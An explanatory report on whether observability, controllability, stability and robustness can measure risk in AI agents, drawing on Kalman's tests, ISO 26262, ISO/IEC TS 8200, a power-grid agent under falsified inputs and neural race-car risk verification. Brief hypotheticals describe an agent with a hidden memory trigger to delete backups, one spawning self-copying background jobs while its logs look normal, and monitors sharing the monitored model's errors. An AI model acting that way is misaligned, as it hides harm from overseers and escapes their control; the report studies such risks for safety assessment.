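# Observability, controllability, stability and robustness as measures of risk in AI agents

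## What the four properties mean and when a property measures risk

Feedback control is the branch of engineering that deals with systems that correct themselves, such as a thermostat that compares a room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating accordingly. Engineers judge such systems by four properties. Observability is whether someone outside can work out the system's internal condition from its inputs and outputs. Controllability is whether inputs can steer that condition, stability is whether the system settles after a disturbance, and robustness is how much change it tolerates before it fails. Since about 2023, researchers and standards bodies have tried to apply these properties to AI agents, hoping to use them to measure risk. AI agents are systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. Whether the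 properties can measure risk depends on exactly what each one means and what is required of a risk measurement.

### The linear model and its counterpart in an agent

Most of the theory starts from two equations:

x' = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is a list of n numbers called the state, x' is its rate of change, u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the input affects it, and C which parts of it appear in the output. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines the state as the least information about the past needed to predict how the past will affect the future. For a set of moving particles, the state is their present positions and momenta, the inputs are the forces on them, and the outputs are anything one can observe directly.

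A language-model agent's state includes its context (the text currently available to the model) and any memory files that persist between sessions. Prompts and tool results are inputs that become part of the state when they enter the context. The agent's outputs are its actions, such as messages, tool calls and file edits. A code repository or bank account that the agent works on has its own state, which anyone predicting the consequences of the agent's actions has to include. Most language models pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the state determines only the probabilities of future behaviour.

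A claim that an agent is observable means little unless it specifies what counts as the agent's state. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that joins the two fields, gives two definitions. In the first, the state is the whole sequence of tokens (word fragments) so far, which grows each time the user or the model adds one. In the second, the state is the activations, the numbers inside the network's layers, while tokens are the inputs and the probabilities of the next token are the output. Observability is trivial under the first definition, because anyone who keeps the full transcript already has the state, but not under the second.

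### Controllability and observability

In control theory, a system is controllable if some input can take the state from any starting value to any chosen value in finite time. (In AI standards and policy, the word usually has a different, looser meaning, that people can direct, override or stop the system.) Kalman's test places B, AB, A²B and so on up to A^(n−1)B side by side in one matrix. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning its columns span n independent directions. The columns of B give the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately, and those of AB give the directions into which the system's own dynamics then turn that push. If some direction lies outside the span of all the columns, no input can reach it.

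Observability is the dual of controllability, and its test uses only A and C. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CA^(n−1) has rank n. If the rank is lower, at least two different starting states produce the same output for all time, whatever the input.

The rank test shows only whether a system is controllable, but a risk score has to show degree. Kalman also gives a version of the test that can measure how controllable the system is. It replaces the row of matrices with an integral over time, now called the controllability Gramian, W. When W is invertible, the least input energy that takes the state from zero to x is xᵀW⁻¹x. A very small eigenvalue of W therefore marks a direction in which inputs can move the state, but only with a very large amount of energy.

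In software engineering, observability refers to the logs, traces and metrics from which an operator reconstructs what a program did. Kalman's property concerns whether such a record, however complete, determines the system's state. Suppose two copies of an agent differ only in that one has an instruction in its memory file to delete the backups when a certain customer writes. Until that customer writes, the two action logs may be identical, and better logging of the actions will not distinguish the copies. In a linear system with constant matrices that passes the rank test, any stretch of the record determines the state, however short it is and whatever the input was. With the agent, however, an observer has to find an input that makes the two copies act differently.

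### Stability and robustness

Aleksandr Lyapunov, who founded stability theory in the 1890s, defined stability for a resting point, say x = 0. The point is stable if, for any chosen margin, a small enough initial displacement keeps the state within that margin forever. It is asymptotically stable if the state also returns to the point. For the linear model with constant A, asymptotic stability holds exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, because each eigenvalue λ corresponds to a pattern of motion that grows or shrinks as e^(λt).

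For nonlinear systems, engineers instead look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. For x' = −x, the function V = x² works because its rate of change is −2x². If V falls strictly everywhere except at the resting point, as it does here, the state returns to that point. Finding V is the hard part. Nosrati and colleagues describe a transformer that Meta trained to propose such functions. It reached 99% accuracy on polynomial systems like those in its training data and at most 12.7% on non-polynomial ones. An agent has no obvious resting point, so anyone who calls one stable must first say what its intended course is and how to measure distance from it.

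Robustness is the size of the largest perturbation that a system tolerates. It depends on the kind of perturbation, how its size is measured and what counts as failure. Once these are chosen, the margin is the largest r such that no perturbation smaller than r causes failure. For example, suppose the true system is x' = (−1 + d)x, where d is an unknown error in the model. The state decays to zero for every d below 1 and grows for every d above 1, so the margin is 1. For a language model, size is often the hardest of the three choices, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a reworded instruction is from the original.

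### A system that looks stable and is not

Let A = diag(−1, 2), let B be the column (1, 0) and let C be the row (1, 0). Written out, the system is

x₁' = −x₁ + u

x₂' = 2x₂

y = x₁

For controllability, AB is the column (−1, 0), a multiple of B, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. For observability, CA is the row (−1, 0), a multiple of C, so the rank is again 1. Because A is diagonal, the same result also follows from a criterion in Gilbert's *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (1963). No input influences a coordinate whose row in B is zero, and no output shows a coordinate whose column in C is zero. Here the second row of B and the second column of C are both zero, so the second coordinate is neither controllable nor observable.

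An engineer who probes this system from outside will calculate its transfer function, the ratio of the Laplace transform of the output to that of the input, as C(sI − A)⁻¹B = 1/(s + 1). The system looks well-behaved because, after a short push at the input, the output jumps and then decays as e^(−t). Meanwhile, x₂ grows exponentially, as x₂(t) = x₂(0)e^(2t). An initial displacement of 0.001 becomes 22 after five units of time and about 485,000 after ten.

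More testing of the same sort does not help, because Kalman proved that a linear system's response to sharp pulses identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. He also found that when a system's matrices change with time, a stable system and an unstable one can even have the same response.

In the model, x₂ never affects the output, but it can still matter in the real system. Gilbert called such cases "hidden instabilities" and argued that once hidden variables get large, couplings that the linear model neglected may become important, or the equipment may suffer physical damage. A loose analogy is an agent that starts a background job which keeps copying itself, while every transcript of the agent's assigned work looks normal.

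Hidden modes can also arise when engineers join parts that are each controllable and observable. For example, a stage with transfer function (s − 1)/(s + 1) might feed a second stage with transfer function 1/(s − 1). The factor (s − 1) cancels in their product, which leaves 1/(s + 1) again, but the unstable second stage is still there. Gilbert wrote his paper largely because engineers kept making errors of this kind in their stability analyses. It is easy to make a similar error with an agent assembled from a model, a memory store and a set of tools. Such an agent is also nonlinear, so it does not have transfer functions to multiply.

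### The case for control theory in AI safety

In the position paper *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier sees two gaps in present research. Much of it consists of empirical findings about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. The field also has no clear way to say which level of a system a safeguard acts on, or how safeguards at different levels affect one another. To address the second gap, he proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training, behaviour and interpretability up to interactions among agents and public policy. Each layer has its own state, measurements and means of control, and ideally provides a guarantee to the layer above, such as a bound on possible outputs. He argues that when a layer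 cannot be described exactly, control theory can still be used to estimate the uncertain degree of control, which is useful in risk assessment.

Perrier's worked illustration treats the n parameters of a model as a state w. At each training step, a control input is subtracted from w and random noise is added. The output is one number, such as a toxicity score, equal to cᵀw plus further noise. A Kalman filter estimates the parameters from that score, and a controller acts on the estimate. Perrier says that this combination is provably optimal. However, the system fails Kalman's rank test for observability, which requires the observability matrix to have rank n. Because A is the identity matrix, the observability matrix is the row cᵀ repeated n times and has rank 1, whatever the size of the model. The filter can therefore track only the combination cᵀw. In the remaining directions the noise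 accumulates uncorrected, and if it reaches more than one direction, the steady-state filter that the calculation assumes does not exist. A developer can read the parameters directly, but if they are treated as hidden, as they are here, a single safety score leaves almost all of the state unobserved.

Perrier considers the objection that language models are too large and too nonlinear for such methods. He replies that stochastic and robust control are designed for systems that engineers know imperfectly, and that approximate models can still yield useful bounds. This is fair, but robust control keeps a system stable only under *bounded* uncertainty, and someone has to establish the bound. Perrier leaves the step from theoretical guarantees to large frontier models to future research. He also considers Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. He answers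 that this is a problem for every method based on optimisation, and that control theory at least has tools for the worst case. The objection still applies to anyone who wants to turn a property into a risk score, since a developer can train a model until the score looks good.

Nosrati and colleagues argue from an engineering perspective that control theory suits language models. They note that common benchmarks test isolated questions and answers, whereas people use these models over many turns in which earlier text affects later behaviour, which is the kind of process control theory describes. They also acknowledge that the approach has delivered little so far. Steering a model with prompts does not guarantee stability, controllers that act on activations rely on local linear approximations, and most controllability results are theoretical and leave out behaviour such as step-by-step reasoning.

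The classical tests do apply almost literally to Mamba, a family of language-model architectures. Its layers are built on the linear equations above, with matrices that partly depend on the input. The survey describes a variant that secures stability by replacing every zero or positive entry on the diagonal of A with −0.00001. This guarantees that the values in the layer's internal memory cannot grow without limit, but a model built from such layers can still write a command that wipes a disk.

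*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. It argues that engineering definitions of control suit a nuclear power plant, but that a teacher or a government can be in control without any of the physical interventions those definitions require. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of what they care about, such as a dependable supply of food, through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control. If the paper is right, an agent could pass every test of controllability while the people around it became less able to get what they want.

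### What makes a property a measure of risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites the definition for the rule that a quantitative analysis must compute both the probability and the consequences of failure scenarios. The definition's weak point is the list of scenarios. Garrick himself later wrote that the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis is that the assessments are incomplete, and he took his example from nuclear power plants, where the practice is most mature.

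The two-state system shows how much of a triplet a control property can provide. Suppose the equipment breaks when x₂ reaches 10. The rank tests reveal a hidden mode, which suggests a scenario. The eigenvalue 2 determines the timing, so the equipment breaks about 4.6 units of time (ln(10,000)/2) after a displacement of 0.001. Neither the tests nor the eigenvalue measures how often a disturbance knocks x₂ away from zero or how much harm a break would do. Estimating these requires records of disturbances and knowledge of what the equipment does.

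So a measured property can inform a risk estimate without being one. A risk metric is a measured quantity that provides information about the probability or severity of harm. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, together with good measurement practice, suggests four tests for a proposed risk metric.

1. There is a repeatable procedure. Another team with the same system should get nearly the same number, so whoever proposes the metric has to specify the state, the perturbations or inputs, the scoring rule and the number of runs. With agents that behave differently from run to run, the number needs an error margin as well.

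2. The number has a known link to harm. A change in it should go with a change in the likelihood or the consequences of some stated scenario. The best evidence is predictive validity, which means that measurements taken beforehand forecast the failures that later occur. A worked-out mechanism is weaker evidence, and a plausible name is none.

3. It adds information beyond the other properties. In the system x' = −kx the state settles at rate k, and the largest model error that the system tolerates before it becomes unstable is also k. Someone who reports a stability score and a robustness score for this system has reported one fact twice, and a total that adds them up overstates the evidence.

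4. It adds information beyond general capability. A stronger model understands instructions better, and for that reason alone it may obey a stop command more reliably and repeat a task more consistently. A controllability score that merely rises with capability would then look like a safety measurement while it repeated what an ordinary benchmark had already shown. The same gain in capability may also raise the severity of whatever harm does occur, so the score could improve while the risk grew.

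The last two tests have the same statistical form. Let H be the harm, M the new measurement, Q the other properties and G general capability. The measurement adds information about harm if the probability of H given M, Q and G differs from the probability of H given Q and G alone. Checking this requires many agents, scores for all of them on each quantity, and a record of which ones later caused harm. The record is usually the hardest to get, because serious failures are rare and developers change their systems often, so an agent that fails may have changed since it was measured.

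## Controllability as a risk class in vehicle and AI standards

Car makers have rated controllability as part of risk since 2011, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, its safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. In that standard, controllability means the chance that people, usually the driver, can still avoid harm after something in the vehicle malfunctions, which is different from its meaning in Kalman's rank test. Standards bodies and legislators have since applied the idea to AI systems, though mostly without quantifying it.

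### From a hazard to a safety level

For the US road-safety regulator, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, worked through the procedure for a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The analysts took one hazard at a time, such as lane centring that cuts out without warning, and considered the driving situations in which it could arise. They used 48 situations for lane centring and 201 for conventional brakes. ISO 26262 rates each combination on three scales:

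- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It measures how likely the vehicle is to be in that driving situation, and leaves out how likely the malfunction is.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

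A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, and the hazard takes the worst level that any situation produces. ASIL D brings the strictest development requirements, including a limit on hardware failures of fewer than 10⁻⁸ per operating hour. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management is enough. With severity and exposure both at their highest, controllability alone decides the level:

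| Class | Share of people who can avoid the harm | ASIL at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | less than 90% | D |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the boundary for C2 from the standard's Annex B. Engineers use 99% when testing for C1, and hazards that don't meet the C2 boundary are classed as C3. Annex B is informative in the current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), so these percentages are guidance and not requirements. Electronic Design adds that analysts have to make many assumptions even with the annex.

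*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out how the whole table follows from the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL. A hazard that moves from C1 to C2 therefore goes up one level, as it would if the likely injuries became one class worse. At the class boundaries, that step means the share of drivers who fail to avoid the harm rises from 1% to 10%.

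In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, controllability is part of the likelihood, because it estimates how often a malfunction in a given situation leads to harm. Its definition therefore includes a link to harm, which most proposed metrics for AI agents lack. It is less clearly independent of the other two ratings. Brewer and colleagues point out that a high-speed situation may have both higher severity and lower controllability, so speed can raise the total through both ratings.

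### What a driver test can show

One way to measure controllability is to put ordinary drivers in a car or simulator, trigger the fault and count how many avoid the crash. Suppose a proportion μ of all drivers can do so. The probability that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is μⁿ. To claim a rate of at least μ with 95% confidence, the tester needs μⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(μ)

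The car industry's Code of Practice for driver-assistance systems (2009) accepts twenty successes in twenty trials as evidence for C2, which has a 90% boundary. At 95% confidence, that result supports a success rate of at least 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. Showing 90% takes 29 trials without a failure. Showing 99% takes 299, or 473 if one driver fails.

Good systems can also fail these tests. If 99.9% of drivers can handle a fault, the chance that all 299 test drivers succeed is only 74%. The result applies only to the fault, situation and system version tested. Because of the cost of testing, engineers commonly use expert judgement to separate C1 from C2. At the highest severity and exposure, the choice between ASIL B and ASIL C may therefore rest on an opinion about whether 1% or 10% of drivers would crash.

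Trials of a software agent are much cheaper, and a developer could run the 2,995 that a rate of 99.9% requires. But the formula holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same population as the cases that matter. Thousands of runs on one set of test prompts establish a rate only for prompts of that kind, and users may send other kinds.

### When nobody is driving

Brewer and colleagues rated the same lane-centring hazards at different levels of automation. At Level 1 the system helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. A sudden loss of lane centring gets ASIL B at either level if the driver is paying attention. It gets ASIL D at Level 2 if the driver is not paying attention, and at Levels 3 to 5, where the system does the driving. These ratings differ only because the assumption about the driver changes. Excessive steering that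 takes the car out of its lane gets ASIL D at every level, even if the driver is paying attention.

The report gives evidence for treating inattentive drivers separately. In simulator experiments, less than an hour of automated driving slowed drivers' braking responses by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. Other studies suggest that a distracted driver needs about ten seconds to refocus on the road, during which a car travelling at 108 km/h covers 300 metres.

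Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at Levels 4 and 5, where some vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so they assumed C3, the most conservative class. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* expects the same class from Level 3 upwards. Giving every such vehicle a C3 is cautious, but the rating then cannot distinguish a driverless car that brakes to a safe stop after a fault from one that keeps going and crashes.

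*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic". According to *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), a component has to meet stricter requirements once a manufacturer installs it in an automated vehicle, even if it contributes nothing to the automation and fails in the same ways as before. This makes the component more expensive for suppliers to develop and harder to reuse.

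Two proposals base controllability on the vehicle's behaviour instead of the driver's. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) redefines it as the ability of the vehicle's emergency manoeuvre to avoid a hazardous event or reduce its consequences. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) splits it into "Transferability", the system's ability to fall back on something safe, and "Predictability", how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do. Shinde, Hajieghrary and some of their colleagues work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

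The second part is less of a departure than it looks. Shinde and colleagues quote the standard's definition as covering the driver's reactions, but Brewer and colleagues quote it as "the timely reactions of the persons involved", which includes passengers and people near the vehicle. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) also reports that the 2018 edition counts other road users who can avert the accident. For example, a pedestrian who sees what a driverless truck is about to do may still get out of its way.

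A fallback system that replaces the driver may not be independent of the function it backs up. A software fault does not usually disable a human driver, but an automatic fallback may share a camera, a power supply or a training set with the main function. Its success rate in ordinary tests would then overstate how often it works when the main function fails. An AI agent supervised by a second model has the same weakness if both models make the same mistakes.

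ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. Much of the concern about AI agents involves systems that run exactly as built and choose a harmful action.

### What the AI standard asks for

In April 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. It defines controllability as the property that lets a controller (an authorised human or another external agent) intervene in how the system functions. The system must represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change its state. The definition thus includes a form of observability.

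"State" has a much coarser meaning here than in control theory. ISO/IEC defines a state as a stage or phase of operation, such as training a model or saving it to disk. Designers should choose states that mean something to the business, last long enough for testing, and are visible to qualified people through logs or debugging tools. They should also define the operations that lead into each state. The specification only requires the system to reach a chosen set of acceptable target states, whereas Kalman's test concerns every possible state.

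ISO/IEC distinguishes being unsafe from failing to work as specified. A credit-scoring system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts the applicant will not repay has failed to work as specified, but it has not entered an unsafe state. Uncertain states also count as unsafe. This rule is demanding for neural networks because, as the specification also states, nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist.

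When a transition to a new state fails, the system can return to its original state and try again. ISO/IEC warns that some side effects, such as those in manufacturing, cannot be undone. Similarly, stopping an agent cannot undo an email it has already sent or a money transfer it has already made.

Handing over control takes time, energy and other resources, and designers should estimate how much. The handover should take place within "reasonable" limits and with little interruption. Either side may be uncertain during the handover, so designers should remove or reduce this uncertainty, for example by having the new controller confirm that the transfer has happened. Developers should then verify and validate the controls with functional and non-functional tests. For a language-model agent, these tests would have to check whether it receives a stop signal and whether it obeys it.

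The specification's definitions and basic framework set no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum handover time or a minimum success rate comparable to the 90% for C2. ISO/IEC defines stability as how far a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay unchanged over a period, but even here the tolerance depends on "business requirements". Two companies could therefore follow the specification and have controls of very different quality.

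### Measuring "stability" in a power-grid agent

Another standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) note that the standard defines properties such as stability but provides no performance metrics for them, and that it mainly suits tasks such as classification. They aim to supply metrics for an agent that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

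The tests ran on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. Results are averages over 35 runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks of grid time. Three programs falsified the measurements that the agent received, while leaving the grid itself alone:

- A random program mimicked faulty sensors. At each step it introduced a new error with a probability between 20% and 100%, and each error lasted half an hour on average.
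- A gradient-based program changed measurements at every step to make the agent's best action look worse. It kept each change within 10%, because grid operators' checks do not detect errors up to that size.
- A learned attacker chose when and how to interfere. It could use changes of up to 10%, or replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number.

Let aₖ be the agent's action at step k with true measurements and a′ₖ its action with false ones. The main measure of stability counts the steps at which they differ:

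D = Σₖ 1[a′ₖ ≠ aₖ]

The bracket equals 1 when the actions differ and 0 otherwise. Tjhay and colleagues also score how similar two different actions are, as (C + V)/2, where

C = ½ (m + h/2)(1/c₁ + 1/c₂)

V = ½ (w/v₁ + w/v₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of switching changes in the two actions, m is the number they share, and h is the number that nearly match. The actions affect v₁ and v₂ substations respectively, with w in common. Identical actions score 1. Two further measures are the total reward lost, ΣRₖ(true) − ΣRₖ(false), and the number of steps before the grid fails. The paper links the number of steps to the standard's property of reachability, which here concerns whether the agent can be driven into a blackout.

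| Source of false measurements | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random, 80% | 26.6 | 0.004 |
| Random, 100% | 33.7 | 0.004 |
| Gradient-based | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 0.025 |

Total reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of their normal values under the gradient-based program, and under random errors at all but the highest rate. Both fell below 30% under the learned attacker. It changed only about twice as many actions as random errors at 80% did, but the difference in damage was much larger, so which actions change, and when, evidently matters more than how many. The attackers also had different powers, so the figures do not compare them at an equal size of disturbance.

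"Stability" in this study means that the output stays the same when someone perturbs the input. This differs from Lyapunov stability, because the grid could stay close to normal even if the action changed at every step. Conversely, an agent that always recommended doing nothing would get a perfect score of D = 0 even as the lines overloaded.

The study's measures of resilience come closer to the control-theory idea. They measure how far the reward or the grid's state departs from the undisturbed run and how long it takes to return. In one run with the learned attacker, the grid returned to its undisturbed state within about 20 steps of a large departure but took about 200 steps after a smaller one. These measures can also mislead. The learned attacker did by far the most damage, yet drops in reward were least frequent under it, at 0.38 per 1,000 steps compared with 0.64 to 0.88 under random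 errors. This is possibly because a blackout ends the run, so no further drops or recoveries can be recorded.

Tjhay and colleagues do not set thresholds for certifying an agent as safe, leaving that to future work with grid operators. They also tested only one agent, so they cannot show whether agents with better scores cause fewer blackouts.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes oversight and robustness legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in electricity supply. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, and disregard or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to halt a system in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It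 sets no reaction time, and its only numerical requirement is that at least two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must guard against attacks such as manipulating training data or crafting inputs to cause mistakes. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness. Tjhay and colleagues developed their metrics partly because the act gives no method for quantifying robustness.

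These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Articles 14 and 15 do not apply to them directly.

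## Robustness as distance to failure in a neural-network race car

The EU AI Act does not specify how to quantify robustness. One way is to record how close each run of a system came to breaking a safety rule. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used such records to calculate risk figures for neural networks that steer a race car and an underwater vehicle. They describe their paper as the first to pose this problem for a neural network in a feedback loop. Robustness here means the distance to breaking the rule, whereas studies of language models usually use the term for how much accuracy a model keeps when its input changes.

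### The margin of a single run

The safety rule requires c(x(t), t) ≥ 0 at every time t, where x(t) is the system's state. For the car, c is the distance to the nearest wall minus a minimum clearance. At each moment, the signed distance is how far the state would have to move to break the rule. If the car is breaking the rule, the signed distance is negative, and its size is how far the state would have to move to comply. A run's robustness, ρ, is the lowest signed distance during the run. A car whose closest approach to breaking the rule is one metre has ρ = 1.

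If ρ is positive, every other path that stays less than ρ away from this one at each moment also obeys the rule, so ρ is a robustness margin in the control-theory sense.

A pass/fail record gives the same result for a car that avoided a crash by a metre and one that avoided it by a centimetre. The margin shows the difference, so a tester can learn something about crashes before any happen. A negative margin, which means the car crashed, is less informative because the damage depends on speed and on what the car hits.

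### From many margins to a risk figure

Sensor noise and different starting positions make ρ vary from run to run, so many runs give a distribution of margins. Cleaveland and colleagues define a cost Z = −ρ, which is positive when a run breaks the rule, and consider several ways to summarise it:

- The expected value is the average cost over all runs.
- Value-at-risk at level β is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β. At β = 0.9, at least nine runs in ten cost no more than this.
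- Conditional value-at-risk at level β is the average cost of the worst 1 − β of runs. At β = 0.9, it averages the worst tenth.

Suppose controller A has a margin of +0.50 m in nine runs and −0.40 m in one, while controller B has a margin of +0.35 m in each of ten runs. Lower costs are better.

| Measure of cost | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| Value-at-risk, β = 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
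| Conditional value-at-risk, β = 0.9 | +0.40 | −0.35 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, β = 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.35 |

A looks better on expected value, and better still on value-at-risk, which at this level does not depend on the tenth run. At any level above 0.9, A's value-at-risk rises to +0.40. Conditional value-at-risk at 0.9 includes only the bad run. At 0.8 it is the average of the bad run and a good one, which is slightly negative even though one run in ten broke the rule. Cleaveland and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign of safety, which this example shows is too lenient.

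B has the lower conditional value-at-risk at every β above 0.4, so B is the better choice for anyone who cares mainly about the worst 60% of runs, or any smaller share. The choice of β depends on how bad a failure would be, which the margins don't measure.

Ten runs are also far too few. By the formula for driver tests, ten clean runs of B support a success rate of only 74% at 95% confidence. Cleaveland and colleagues use a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It says that the true value-at-risk at level β is no higher than the sample's value-at-risk at level β + c, where for N independent runs

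c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N )

With 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, c is about 0.016, so the 91.6th percentile of the sample is an upper bound on the true 90th percentile.

Conditional value-at-risk needs one more assumption, a worst possible cost b that the tester knows in advance, because no number of runs reveals how bad an unseen run could be. The bound then treats a share √(ln(1/δ) / 2N) of all runs as if they cost b. With 50,000 runs, that share is about 0.55%. (The formula printed in the paper interchanges β and 1 − β relative to the paper's own definition, so anyone who reuses it has to correct this.)

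### Six controllers in a hallway

The one-tenth-scale race car had to take a right-angle turn in a hallway without hitting the walls. Its controller used 21 distance readings from a lidar (a laser range sensor) to choose a steering command. Cleaveland and colleagues trained six neural-network controllers in simulation with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Each had two layers of either 64 or 128 neurons.

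They then ran every controller 50,000 times with each of three simulated sensors. The "clean" lidar gave true distances with a little noise, as in training. A second version dropped five random rays for a whole run, to mimic reflective surfaces. The third was a generative network that had learned from recordings of the real sensor to imitate its readings. The table gives conditional value-at-risk at β = 0.9, with 95% confidence:

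| Controller | Clean lidar | Dropped rays | Learned lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DDPG, 64 × 64) | −0.080 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| 2 (TD3, 64 × 64) | −0.044 | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| 3 (DDPG, 128 × 128) | −0.030 | 0.201 | 0.184 |
| 4 (DDPG, 64 × 64) | −0.079 | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| 5 (TD3, 128 × 128) | −0.056 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| 6 (TD3, 64 × 64) | −0.044 | 0.078 | 0.103 |

Every controller has a negative figure with the clean lidar and a positive one with the two less ideal sensors. Value-at-risk changes sign in the same way, so roughly a tenth or more of the runs with those sensors broke the rule. Controller 1 has the best figure with the clean lidar but the second worst with the learned one, while controller 6 goes from second worst to best.

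Comparing how the controllers rank under each condition gives a small test of predictive validity. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For conditional value-at-risk, the correlation between the clean and learned lidars is −0.09, so the clean test is almost no help in predicting which controller will do best with the learned lidar. The correlation between dropped rays and the learned lidar is 0.94. For value-at-risk, that second correlation is only 0.60, partly because controller 4 has the best value-at-risk with dropped rays but a worse tail. Six controllers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that testing with a crude imitation of the right fault is better than many thousands of runs without it.

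Controllers 2 and 6 have the same design and training algorithm and differ only because of randomness in training, yet controller 6 does better with both degraded sensors. A risk figure therefore applies only to the trained network it was measured on, and a developer who retrains the network has to measure the risk again.

These figures all come from simulation. To check the learned lidar, Cleaveland and colleagues compared the steering commands it produced with those from real recordings. For all six controllers, its commands were closer to those from the recordings than the other two sensors' commands were, although for controller 5 the pattern still differed considerably.

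### How far a risk figure carries over

Cleaveland and colleagues also show that the risk in the real system is at most the risk in the tested system plus Δ, where Δ is the largest distance between matching paths in the two systems. If the risks of two controllers differ by at least 2Δ in the tested system, their ranking is certain to hold in the real system. In the worked example, A and B differ by 0.75 in conditional value-at-risk at 0.9, so B remains the better choice if paths shift by no more than 0.375 m.

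If Δ is calculated from how strongly each component amplifies small changes, the resulting bound grows with time because each step's error feeds into the next. The bound stops growing if the system has a form of stability in which similar disturbances always lead to similar paths. A robustness guarantee can thus depend on stability, which makes it harder to count the two as separate evidence.

For the race car, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. In 5,000 paired runs with dropped rays and with the learned lidar, the largest gap between paths was 2.6 to 2.9, depending on the controller. But the controllers' conditional value-at-risk with dropped rays differed by at most 0.12. Replacing the largest gap with the conditional value-at-risk of the gap gives a tighter bound, but it is still 11 to 21 times the risk measured with the learned lidar. The tighter bound also requires paired runs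 of the real system, and as the paper acknowledges, a tester who has those runs can calculate the real risk directly.

The underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline on the seafloor, staying within a set range of distances from it. It could leave that range if it returned within a time limit, so the example shows that margins also work for rules with deadlines. Cleaveland and colleagues ran four controllers 5,000 times in a simplified model and 300 times in a detailed physics simulator. This time, conditional value-at-risk gave the same ranking in both. One controller showed the same pattern as controller A. In the physics simulator, its value-at-risk was −6.0, well within the rule, but its conditional value-at-risk was +8.8.

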